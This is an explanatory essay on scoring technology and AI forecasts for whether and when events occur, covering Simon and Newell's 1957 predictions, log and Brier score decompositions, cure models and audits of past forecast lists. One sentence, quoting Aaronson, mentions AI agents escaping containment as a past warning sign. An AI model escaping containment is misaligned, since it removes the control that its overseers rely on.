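# Whether and when: scoring technology and AI predictions for occurrence and for timing

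## What a dated prediction claims and the two ways it can fail

A dated prediction is a statement that some event will happen by a certain time, such as that a computer will win the world chess championship within ten years. It makes two claims, one about whether the event will happen and one about when, and either can be wrong. The difference matters to anyone who plans around a new technology, but a missed deadline alone doesn't show whether the technology will arrive late or never.

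One early and well-documented case is *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, made four predictions about what computers would do in the next ten years. Simon delivered the paper as a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ended on 14 November 1967.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording of Simon's four predictions. Simon said that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", with the proviso "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also said that within the same ten years a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The other two predictions were that computers would write music of aesthetic value, and that most theories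 in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. In November 1967 no computer was close to the chess title, and none had discovered and proved an important theorem.

### When the chess and theorem predictions came true

Chess is the easier of the two to put a date on. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. The *signed timing error* is the actual date minus the predicted date, so a positive number means the event came late. Here it is +29.5 years. Because "within ten years" gives a latest date rather than a best guess, this is the smallest error the wording allows. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon admitted to being off by a factor of four, since it took forty years instead of ten.

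Some readers disputed even the chess result. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out that the match was not for the official world title. In a reply, Crocker (1997) doubted that Deep Blue would have survived the qualifying rounds, because IBM had tuned it to beat one man. They have a point on the most literal reading, since no computer has ever held the title. But under the proviso, the prediction does not apply if the rules keep computers out, so a strict judge would have to call it void rather than wrong. Most people have taken Kasparov's defeat as the event that Simon meant.

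The theorem prediction takes more work to score, because the computer has to discover and prove a theorem that is both new and important. Results that meet some of these conditions go back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that regions that share a border have different colours. They used about 1,200 hours of computing time to check some 1,500 configurations. The theorem is important, but people had conjectured it in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken designed the argument themselves.

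Twenty years later, a program did more of the work. EQP, a theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, solved a logic problem from the 1930s by proving that all Robbins algebras are Boolean. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) presented the solution. Argonne dates the proof to 10 October 1996, after an eight-day search, and reports that its mathematician Larry Wos considered it a far bigger deal than beating chess masters. McCune, who ran the program, did not know the answer beforehand. Still, in a statement reprinted by Mathesis Universalis (1997), McCune wrote that the work had involved more than typing in the conjecture and "pushing a button". Someone had to run the program many times, study its output and adjust the search.

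By 2002 computers had met each of the prediction's conditions, but never all of them at once. Colton, in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, tested the prediction against the record up to that year. Theorem provers had proved important statements that people had supplied. A program called Graffiti had proposed conjectures about graphs that mathematicians investigated in more than 60 papers, but it proved none of them itself. A few programs had both found and proved results in geometry and algebra, but mathematicians did not regard those results as important. Colton thought the prediction failed mainly because it assumed, without stating it, that the computer would work autonomously.

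AI produced clearly important results autonomously in 2026. In mid-May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, OpenAI described it as the first prominent open problem that AI had solved on its own. A person had posed the question, though the model's answer contradicted Erdős's conjecture.

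The closest fit to the 1957 wording came on 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and that no method can do fundamentally better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result. The question had been central to its field for more than fifty years, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. A computer had also found the value 9/4, which first appeared in October, as an upper bound, in the same collection of machine-generated mathematics.

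The Riemann hypothesis is more famous but fits less well. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found in work with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. No result scores higher on importance, but Bernhard Riemann proposed the statement in 1859, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes, and a mathematician shared the work of proving it.

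| Reading of the prediction | First event that fits | Date | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion in a match | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 11 May 1997 | +29.5 years |
| A computer holds the world chess title | None | None | None yet, or void under the proviso |
| A computer does an essential part of an important proof | Four colour theorem | 1976 | about +9 years |
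| A program finds the proof of a statement that people supplied | Robbins problem | 10 October 1996 | +28.9 years |
| A program settles a prominent open problem on its own | Unit distance disproof | mid-May 2026 | +58.5 years |
| A program finds both the statement and the proof | Matrix multiplication exponent | 24 November 2026 | +59.0 years |

The last row is the best answer for the theorem because it fits the ordinary meaning of each word in the prediction. If "discover" means only discovering a proof, the Robbins problem already satisfies the prediction, and the error is half as large.

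### Why a question about occurrence needs a date

On 14 November 1967 both predictions were wrong about occurrence. A forecaster makes this kind of mistake, a *whether-error*, by expecting an event within a stated period when it does not happen, or by expecting it not to happen when it does. The *horizon* is the last date on which the event can happen and still be counted by a judge. A forecast is *realised* once its event has happened, whatever the date. Only a realised forecast has a *when-error*, which is the gap between the predicted and actual dates. If the event has not happened by the day of scoring, the forecast is *censored*, a term from survival analysis, and nobody can yet tell whether the event is late or will never happen. The theorem prediction was still censored when Colton examined it some 35 years after its deadline.

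A forecast without a horizon stays unresolved until the event happens. Let T be the date of the event, with T infinite if it never happens. "It will happen" then means only that T is finite. On any day t, an observer knows either that T has passed, which confirms the forecast, or that T is later than t. In the second case, the event could still happen next year or never, so no amount of waiting can refute the forecast. "It will happen by date h", however, is confirmed or refuted by day h at the latest.

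A prediction with no deadline can be refuted only if a discovery rules the event out for good. For example, a discovery in May 2026 refuted every prediction that the unit distance conjecture would be proved. Technology milestones are rarely ruled out this way, so in practice every usable question about whether something will happen needs a date. Conversely, a single event can refute a sceptic's claim that something will never happen, but no finite wait can confirm it.

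Simon made an undated forecast in the same speech. He said that in "a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* observes that this forecast had no explicit timeline. In 2020 Conversable Economist judged that the world was still a considerable distance from that point, but this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because "a visible future" sets no deadline.

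The choice of horizon can also reverse the verdict on a record. On the readings preferred above, the chess and theorem predictions score none out of two with a horizon of November 1967, one out of two at the end of 2002, and two out of two in December 2026. A critic who cites the pair as hype and an admirer who cites it as foresight can agree on when each prediction came true. The number of realised predictions can rise over time but cannot fall, so a forecaster who says that everything will happen eventually looks better with each later audit. The remedy is to fix the horizon before looking at the outcomes.

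Average timing errors can mislead in a similar way. An average over realised forecasts leaves out those still open, which often have the longest delays. In 2002 the average error for the pair would have been +29.5 years, because only the chess prediction had an error to measure. By December 2026 it was about +44 years.

### Vague wording and moved milestones

Some apparent timing errors come from the wording of a forecast rather than the speed of events. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. Muehlhauser searched for earlier audits, collected old forecasting exercises, and commissioned a new study from the researchers behind one of the more transparent audits. The main finding was that it is hard to learn much of value from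 any of them, and the first reason listed was imprecise wording.

Some of the old forecasts were clear enough to judge. One from 1972 predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. But a 1964 forecast predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991, and Muehlhauser asks what "wide access" means. Networked computers spread steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether the phrase means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. The forecast was on time if thousands are enough, but if it takes billions, wide access arrived many years late. The timing error therefore comes entirely from the reader's choice of a number. Two other 1964 forecasts, of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988 at the latest and "high-IQ machines" by 2000, have the same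 fault.

Simon and Newell's music prediction belongs with these. It required critics to accept the music as "possessing considerable aesthetic value", but Simon and Newell did not specify which critics or how many. Simon told the same audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting, so a generous reader could call the prediction almost fulfilled when Simon made it.

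Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The commissioned study could find figures only for other years, so it had to estimate the number for 2000. Many forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good record for someone who was 50% confident in each and a poor one for someone who was 90% confident. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts.

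A second fault arises only after the event, when people change what the milestone was. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" over AI. He recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years earlier even sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the signs that it was time to panic, including AI agents escaping containment and AI solving the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Once such things had happened, some people said that nobody had ever doubted them and named a harder test. For scoring, this turns a realised forecast back into a censored one.

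A strict reading of a prediction moves the milestone only if it adds a condition that was not in the original wording. Colton's insistence that the computer discover its theorem applies a condition from the original wording, as does the complaint that Deep Blue never held a title. Demanding that the computer also invent the branch of mathematics would move the milestone.

People also change milestones by accident when they retell predictions. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* states Simon's chess prediction as a victory over "a grand master". Computers managed that in the late 1980s, so using this version would cut the chess error from 29.5 years to little more than 20. A recollection in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates the prediction to 1956, which also moves the deadline. Colton quotes the theorem prediction without the word "new".

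One protection is to appoint a judge in advance. The Fredkin Foundation did this for a milestone close to Simon's when it set up prizes for automatic theorem proving. The American Mathematical Society's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* describes one of them, the Leibniz Prize, for the proof of a "substantial" theorem in which a computer "played a major role". One criterion was that the paper be a natural candidate for one of the better mathematical journals, and a committee of the society was to decide. Support for the prizes later ended, and the society has no plans for further awards, so a forecaster who had relied on that committee to judge a fifty-year prediction would now have no judge.

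Clear wording and a fixed milestone make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of error and count them. The chess and theorem predictions both failed by their date and came true later, but they were chosen for their fame, so they can't be used to estimate how many of all the forecasts that failed by their date came true later, or how much later.

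## How to score occurrence and timing separately

A forecast such as "90% within ten years" combines the claims about whether and when in one number. To separate them, let F(t) be the probability that the event has happened by time t, counting from the day of the forecast, and write it as a product:

F(t) = p × G(t)

Here p is the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is the probability that it happens by time t, given that it ever happens. As t grows, G rises from 0 to 1, but F rises only to p. The remaining 1 − p is the probability that the event never happens.

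### A model from medical statistics

Statisticians call this a *cure model*. Ordinary survival analysis assumes that every patient will eventually have the event, such as a relapse, whereas a cure model allows that some never will. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces such models to the 1940s and lists later uses in credit scoring and engineering reliability. In an audit of old predictions, the predictions take the place of the patients, and p is the share whose events ever happen. For a single prediction, p is only a degree of belief, and it can't be measured from one outcome.

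In this model, a low p looks the same as a long delay until enough time has passed. Suppose an auditor follows 100 predictions, and four come true every year for ten years. Perhaps p is 0.4 and the dates are spread evenly over ten years, so the other 60 events will never happen. But p could also be 0.8 with dates spread over twenty years, or 1 with dates spread over twenty-five. In all three cases F(t) equals 0.04t up to year 10, so the ten years of data fit them equally well. An eleventh year of data would show whether p is 0.4, but the auditor couldn't distinguish 0.8 from 1 until year 21.

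In general, follow-up has to last beyond the latest date at which the event could still happen to anyone who will ever have it. If it stops earlier, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain, the data cannot show whether a patient with no event so far is cured or will relapse later. They recommend looking for a plateau in the survival curve, which plots the share of patients who have not yet had the event. In a leukaemia trial with about 7.3 years of follow-up, the curve was flat for more than a year at the end. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling.

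Several formal tests use the same idea. If follow-up is too short, events keep happening up to the end of a large study, so a long gap between the last event and the last observation is evidence that follow-up was long enough. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) adds a way to estimate how long a study would need to run. Stopping early can substantially affect the results. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which early estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from later ones, and in no predictable direction.

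Technology forecasts are a harder case than cancer trials because oncologists have some idea of how late a relapse can come, but nobody knows how late an invention can. On its most natural reading, Simon and Newell's theorem prediction took 69 years to come true. An auditor who reports that "30% of these events will never happen" is therefore relying on an assumption about late arrivals. It is safer to score only what the forecaster said about the period up to a fixed horizon H, without estimating p.

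### Splitting the log score

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and it becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. Let f(t) be the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening in year t. If the event comes in year t, before the horizon, the score is log f(t). Because f(t) equals F(H) times f(t)/F(H), and the logarithm of a product is a sum,

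log f(t) = log F(H) + log [f(t)/F(H)]

The first term, the whether-part, scores the forecast on whether the event happens by H. The ratio in the second term is the probability of year t given that the event happens by H, and its logarithm is the when-part. If the event has not happened by H, the score is log(1 − F(H)), and timing is not scored because there is no date to compare with the forecast.

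The split is exact. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) derives a general form of it for forecasts where only one region of outcomes matters, such as large financial losses. In the cure model, p appears in both f(t) and F(H) and cancels out of their ratio, so the when-part depends only on G. The whether-part depends on both p and G. Someone who is certain the event will happen but gives it only a 20% chance of coming before H gets the same whether-part as someone who gives it a 20% chance of ever happening but is sure it would come before H if it did, because the whether-part only scores the probability that the event occurs by H.

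Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 90% chance of happening within ten years. A puts 30% of that probability in each of years 1 to 3 and spreads the remaining tenth evenly over years 4 to 10. Forecaster B gives the event a 50% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. The event happens in year 8.

For A, the whether-part is log 0.9, or −0.11. Year 8 has a seventh of a tenth of A's probability (about 1.4%), so the when-part is log(1/70), or −4.25. For B, the whether-part is log 0.5, or −0.69, and the when-part is log 0.1, or −2.30.

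| Forecaster | Whether-part | When-part | Total if the event comes in year 8 | Total if nothing happens by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.11 | −4.25 | −4.35 | −2.30 |
| B | −0.69 | −2.30 | −3.00 | −0.69 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. A scored better on occurrence but much worse on timing, and B wins overall because it gave year 8 almost four times as much probability as A did. B would also have won if the event had not happened, entirely because of its occurrence score. If the event had come in year 2, A would have won, with a score of −1.31 to B's −3.00.

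The when-part depends on the unit of time, so A's scores of −4.25 for timing and −0.11 for occurrence do not show that A was forty times worse at timing. If the forecasters had spread each year's probability evenly over its months and the event's month counted as the outcome, both when-parts would fall by log 12, or 2.48, while the whether-parts would stay the same. The difference between A and B on each part does not depend on the unit, so forecasters can still be compared on each part.

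Subtracting a baseline from each score makes it easier to compare one forecaster's occurrence and timing scores. The forecasting site Metaculus uses 50% as the baseline for yes-or-no questions and an even spread for dates, according to its *Scores FAQ*. B's forecast happens to match both. Relative to these baselines, A gained 0.59 on occurrence and lost 1.95 on timing.

### Honest forecasts and unfinished questions

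A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Some plausible rules aren't proper. Metaculus gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six, under a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to what happened. Someone who honestly says 17% averages 0.72 points, but someone who says 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast gets the best average.

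Both parts of the split are proper, meaning that a forecaster has no reason to misstate the chance of the event by H in the whether-part, or the relative chances of the years before H in the when-part. Holzmann and Klar discuss a shortcut that is not proper, which scores log f(t) when the event happens and leaves out forecasts whose event does not. Under that rule, B could double every yearly probability, raising the total to 100%, and improve from −3.00 to −2.30 if the event happened, with no penalty if it did not. Dividing f(t) by F(H) removes the incentive to exaggerate.

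Auditors often want to score a forecast before its horizon. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues explain how to do this fairly in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026). The auditor merges the forecaster's probabilities for all dates after the audit, and for never, into a single outcome, "not yet", and scores the simplified forecast. Suppose A and B are audited at the end of year 5 and nothing has happened. A gave "not yet" a 16% chance and scores −1.81, while B gave it 75% and scores −0.29. These scores don't depend on how A and B divided that probability between year 6, year 60 and never.

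Counting only the questions that have already resolved is a mistake. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" on any day before then but "no" only at the end. Before the deadline, every resolved question of this kind would be a "yes", so the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities would look best. Metaculus also averages scores over a question's whole planned life, so the days between an early "yes" and the planned closing date score zero. Otherwise, people could improve their scores by starting near 100% and lowering their forecast as the deadline approached.

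The log score is hard to apply to old predictions because it needs a probability for every year, and many forecasters gave only a date. Taken literally, a bare date gives every other year a probability of zero, so a prediction that is off by one year scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by adding a small constant to every forecast's probability density. For bare dates, auditors usually use the signed timing error instead.

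### The Brier score summed over dates

The Brier score for a single date is the squared difference between the forecast probability that the event has happened by then and the outcome, which is 1 if it has happened and 0 if it hasn't. To cover timing as well, an auditor can compute this score at the end of every year up to the horizon and add the results. A lower total is better. Statisticians call the continuous version the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS.

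When a forecaster is certain of a single year, the summed Brier score counts the year-ends at which the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster names year 3 and the event comes in year 8, the forecast is wrong at the end of years 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so it scores 5, which is the delay in years. With a 10-year horizon, a forecaster who was certain that the event would never happen is wrong only at the end of years 8, 9 and 10 and scores 3, which is better than the score for predicting the event five years early. Extending the horizon to year 20 leaves the first score at 5 but raises the second to 13. The relative penalties for errors about occurrence and errors about timing therefore depend on the horizon.

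The summed Brier score can also rank forecasters differently from the log score. Suppose forecaster C is as confident as A that the event will happen but expects it later. C puts 30% of the 90% in each of years 5 to 7 and spreads the remaining tenth evenly over the other seven years. The event again comes in year 8.

| Forecaster | Log score | Brier score at year 10 only | Brier score summed over years 1 to 10 |
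|---|---|---|---|
| A (90%, expected in years 1 to 3) | −4.35 | 0.01 | 3.90 |
| B (50%, spread evenly) | −3.00 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| C (90%, expected in years 5 to 7) | −4.35 | 0.01 | 1.24 |

A and C gave year 8 the same small probability, so their log scores are equal even though C was nearly right about the date. The summed Brier score gives C credit for being close, and C narrowly beats B. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, objects to this kind of credit. Under the CRPS, a forecaster does well when the outcome is near the middle of the forecast, even if the forecast put little probability there, and Du argues that only the log score can be interpreted directly in terms of probability. But credit for being close is useful for planning, because a planner who prepared for year 7 has lost little by year 8, while one who prepared for year 2 has waited six years.

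The log score is also easier to use when forecasts have different follow-up periods. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the log score stays proper when observation ends at random times, and shows that common versions of the summed Brier score do not. Jonkers and colleagues correct the Brier version by weighting cases based on how likely each was to remain under observation. Neither score needs this correction if every forecast has a horizon fixed in advance.

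### The double penalty

A third approach is to treat every year as a separate question. The forecaster gives the probability that the event happens in each year, and the auditor adds up the squared errors. This treats late events very differently from summing over dates. If someone is certain of year 3 and the event comes in year 8, year 3 counts as a false alarm and year 8 as a miss. The total is 2, and it would still be 2 if the event came in year 4 or year 50. Someone who ruled the event out is wrong only in year 8 and scores 1.

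Meteorologists call this problem the *double penalty*. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) gives the example of a storm that arrives 10 km from where the model predicted, which a point-by-point comparison counts as both a false alarm and a miss. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) attributes the term to work from 2008 and applies it to shifts in time as well as space.

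Using probabilities does not remove the problem. On year-by-year scoring, A and C both get 1.19, which is worse than the 1.00 for ruling the event out, even though C expected it only about a year too early. B does better, with 0.925, by spreading its probability evenly. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, derives the general tendency of squared error to favour forecasts that vary less. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.6, and the average error stays fixed, the forecast with the best score varies only 60% as much as the weather does. A modeller can therefore improve the score by blurring the forecast.

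The yearly Brier score gives no credit for near misses, even though a forecast that is slightly off can be much more useful than a vague one. The score is still proper, so it gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their probabilities. Forecasters who spread their probability more widely than their beliefs warrant should expect to score worse.

Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014) show this in *A new error measure for forecasts of household-level, high resolution electrical energy consumption*, using a battery that has to charge before a household's peak in demand. They compared four forecasts of one peak. An accurate forecast had an error of 0.20, a flat line with no peak had 0.82, a forecast with the right peak slightly displaced in time had 0.99, and one with the peak far from its true time had 1.00. The flat line is useless for planning the battery, yet it had a lower error than the slightly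 mistimed forecast, which would still have allowed a moderate reduction in the peak.

Haben and colleagues let the scorer move forecast values by a limited number of time steps before measuring the error. The displaced forecast's error fell to 0.79 with a limit of one step and to 0.20, the same as the accurate forecast's, with a limit of three. The flat forecast's error did not fall. They also report how far the values had to move, because a small error after a large shift does not indicate a good forecast. This measures the size of the peak separately from its timing.

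For technology predictions, the equivalent is to count a prediction as correct if the event happens within, say, two years of the predicted date. Delays within that window get no penalty and longer ones get the full double penalty, so the verdict can depend on the window's width. The log-score split doesn't require choosing a window, because it scores occurrence once, in the whether-part, and timing once, in the when-part.

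### The stretch test

The scores above measure how accurate a forecaster's timing was, but not whether the forecaster expected events too early or too late. One way to find out is to multiply every predicted waiting time by the same factor and score the forecasts again. The forecaster probably expected events too early if longer waiting times improve the scores, and too late if shorter ones do.

Levermore (2023) applied this test to 32 narrow tasks in a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, who had estimated when each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore multiplied and divided the waiting times by 1.2 and 1.5 and recalculated the Brier score each time. The original dates scored best. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random to check whether the researchers knew which tasks would become feasible sooner.

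In the model, a stretch by a factor k replaces F(t) with F(t/k). With k = 3, the 27% that forecaster A gave to each of years 1 to 3 becomes 9% for each of years 1 to 9. When the event comes in year 8, A's log score improves from −4.35 to −2.41, which is better than B's. The improvement shows that A's forecast was reasonable except that it expected the event too soon.

But A's score also improves if nothing happens in ten years, from −2.30 to −1.68, because the stretch moves some of A's probability beyond the horizon. Lowering p would have a similar effect. The stretched forecast gives the event an 81% chance by year 10, and A could have reached the same figure by keeping every date and cutting every probability by a tenth. If the forecasts are scored at only one date, a better score after stretching does not show whether the events are late or will never happen. To learn about timing alone,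 the auditor has to stretch only the when-part or score the forecasts at several dates.

The test assumes that one factor fits every event, so it can miss errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that were too early for robots and too late for software. Doubling the waiting times also doubles the gap between the 10% and 90% dates, so part of any improvement may come from the wider range rather than from the later dates. If one cause, such as a sudden increase in computing power, speeds up many tasks at once, 32 tasks provide much less evidence than 32 independent events would.

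Rounding can also make the test less sensitive. Levermore scored the tasks at 5.5 years and rounded each forecast to one of the stated probabilities. For 13 of the 32 tasks, the median answers were 10% at five years and 50% at ten. These count as 10% at 5.5 years, and none of the four stretches changes that, so these tasks score the same in every version. Levermore notes that a better analysis would estimate the full probability curve through the three answers.

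### The pace multiplier

The stretch test needs forecasts whose horizons have passed. A *pace multiplier* can be calculated partway through the forecast period. It is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the forecast implied. If a test score was forecast to rise by 40 points in a year and rose by 20, the multiplier is 0.5.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses this measure to grade *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the group published in April 2025. It puts progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 0.65 of the predicted pace. Dividing a predicted waiting time by this multiplier gives a new date. The scenario describes a takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, over the course of 2027. January 2027 was about 1.75 years after publication, and 1.75 divided by 0.65 is about 2.7 years, which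 moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027. Its end moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. A multiplier of 0.65 equals a stretch factor of 1.54, so a takeoff that took one year in the scenario would take about a year and a half.

The calculation assumes a constant pace. AI Futures Project does not expect this, because growth in computing power and in the number of researchers is likely to slow. Correcting for this moves its takeoff estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

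The choice of reference path matters at least as much. One measure in the grading is the length of coding task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the scenario's own model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the group's original graph, which contained an error. The same observations are therefore on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which path is used as the forecast.

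The result also depends on how the measures are combined. Averages over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while the mean over individual predictions was 0.75 and the median 0.84. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and AI Futures Project preferred the category figures so that this one subject would not dominate. Averaging speeds can also hide a delay. If two events were each expected in ten years and progress ran at 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected pace, the average multiplier would be 1.0, but the events would take 20 and 6.7 years, an average of 13.3 years instead of ten.

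A pace multiplier also does not measure p. Unless it is zero, it produces a date for the event, so using it assumes that the event lies on the path that the measures are following. A test score can keep rising at 0.65 of the expected pace even if the event it was supposed to lead to never happens.

### Why average timing error flatters forecasters

The most common summary of timing is the average signed timing error of the predictions that came true. This average leaves out events that are still open, as with the chess and theorem predictions in 2002.

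Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak, when they want to know how long patients live after their first symptoms but have data only on those who have died. The data leave out patients who will die later, so the average survival time comes out too short. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review ways to correct this bias, which statisticians call right truncation. In one set of early COVID-19 data, *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates an average incubation period of 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one.

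The bias can be far larger for technology forecasts, because the delays are long compared with the time between forecast and audit. Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of many inventions will arrive in five years, but those that ever arrive do so at a steady rate with an average wait of twenty years. The forecaster is then fifteen years too early on average. When an auditor checks after ten years, about 39% of the inventions that will ever arrive have done so, with an average wait of 4.6 years. The average signed timing error for these is −0.4 years, so the auditor would conclude that the forecaster was slightly too cautious.

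Inventions that never arrive do not change this result. If half of the forecaster's ideas were impossible, the auditor would have fewer events to average, but the expected average would still be −0.4 years. The forecaster could therefore add any number of hopeless predictions without harming their timing record.

The bias also favours optimists over sceptics. In a ten-year audit, an event predicted for year 5 can count as at most five years late, and one predicted for year 9 as at most one year late, because anything later drops out of the average. Early events have no similar limit, so if a sceptic predicts year 30 and the event comes in year 4, the full error of −26 years goes into the average. Over a short audit, people who expect everything soon will seem more accurate than they are, while people who expect long delays are judged mainly on events that came earlier than they predicted.

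The when-part of the log score also uses only events that happened by the horizon, but it doesn't have this bias. It compares the actual date with what the forecaster would have said if told that the event would come before H. The problem is hard to see in the example because the forecaster said only "five years" and gave no such conditional forecast. Someone who correctly expected an average wait of twenty years would also have expected the events that came before H to take 4.6 years on average, and would score well on both parts.

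An audit that has only bare dates can still reduce the bias by including the open predictions at their current delay. At year 10 each is already five years late, so this gives a lower bound on the average error. In the example, if every invention is possible, 61% are still open, and the lower bound is +2.9 years, compared with an average of −0.4 when they are left out. A median can do better when most of the events have happened, because the exact length of the longest delays doesn't affect it. Correcting the average requires an assumption about how late the remaining events will be, and Seaman and colleagues warn that truncated data may not be enough to determine this.

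A report of timing error should also give the number of predicted events that happened, since a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, but asking experts produced the most forecasts whose events had happened.

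## Audits of published technology forecasts

Few forecasters have checked their own predictions, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who collected other people's forecasts decades later. Some of these audits do not separate errors about whether something would happen from errors about when. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those fifty years with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. That total combines realised predictions with censored ones, which were still in progress.

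### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes their five-point scale:

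1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": a prediction that has not come true but might
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

An innovation counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that threshold. Two of the four best-rated items were the pervasive use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

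The scale lets judges distinguish events they think are late, which they rate "Not Yet", from those they think will never happen, which they rate "Oops". Averaging the ratings loses this distinction. If four judges rate an item "Okay" and four rate it "Oops", the average is 3, the value for "Not Yet", although none of them thinks the event is merely late. The pass mark is also strict. If seven judges rate an item "Okay" and one rates it "Not Yet", it averages 2.125 and fails. A summary of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* on Nokia's website reports that more than 55–60% of the items did not occur in the twentieth century, but an item can also fail because the judges disagreed.

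Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, graded the same hundred items alone and got a similar total. He judged that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% were close. The close ones may include some that came true a few years late and some that came true only in part, so 25% is not an estimate of how many were late.

Some of the worst-rated predictions are still unresolved. Nobody had put a person into hibernation for months by 2026. Armies have shot down ballistic missiles with ground-based interceptors, but an interceptor can cost millions of dollars, so whether the missile-defense prediction has now come true depends on what "inexpensive" means.

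Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, but they wrote that a responsible opinion could be found for "a great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to occur. Their next list supports his reading, although they could have meant only that most items were fairly likely. It contains 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five, or 17% to 83%. Items on the main list should therefore have been above 83%.

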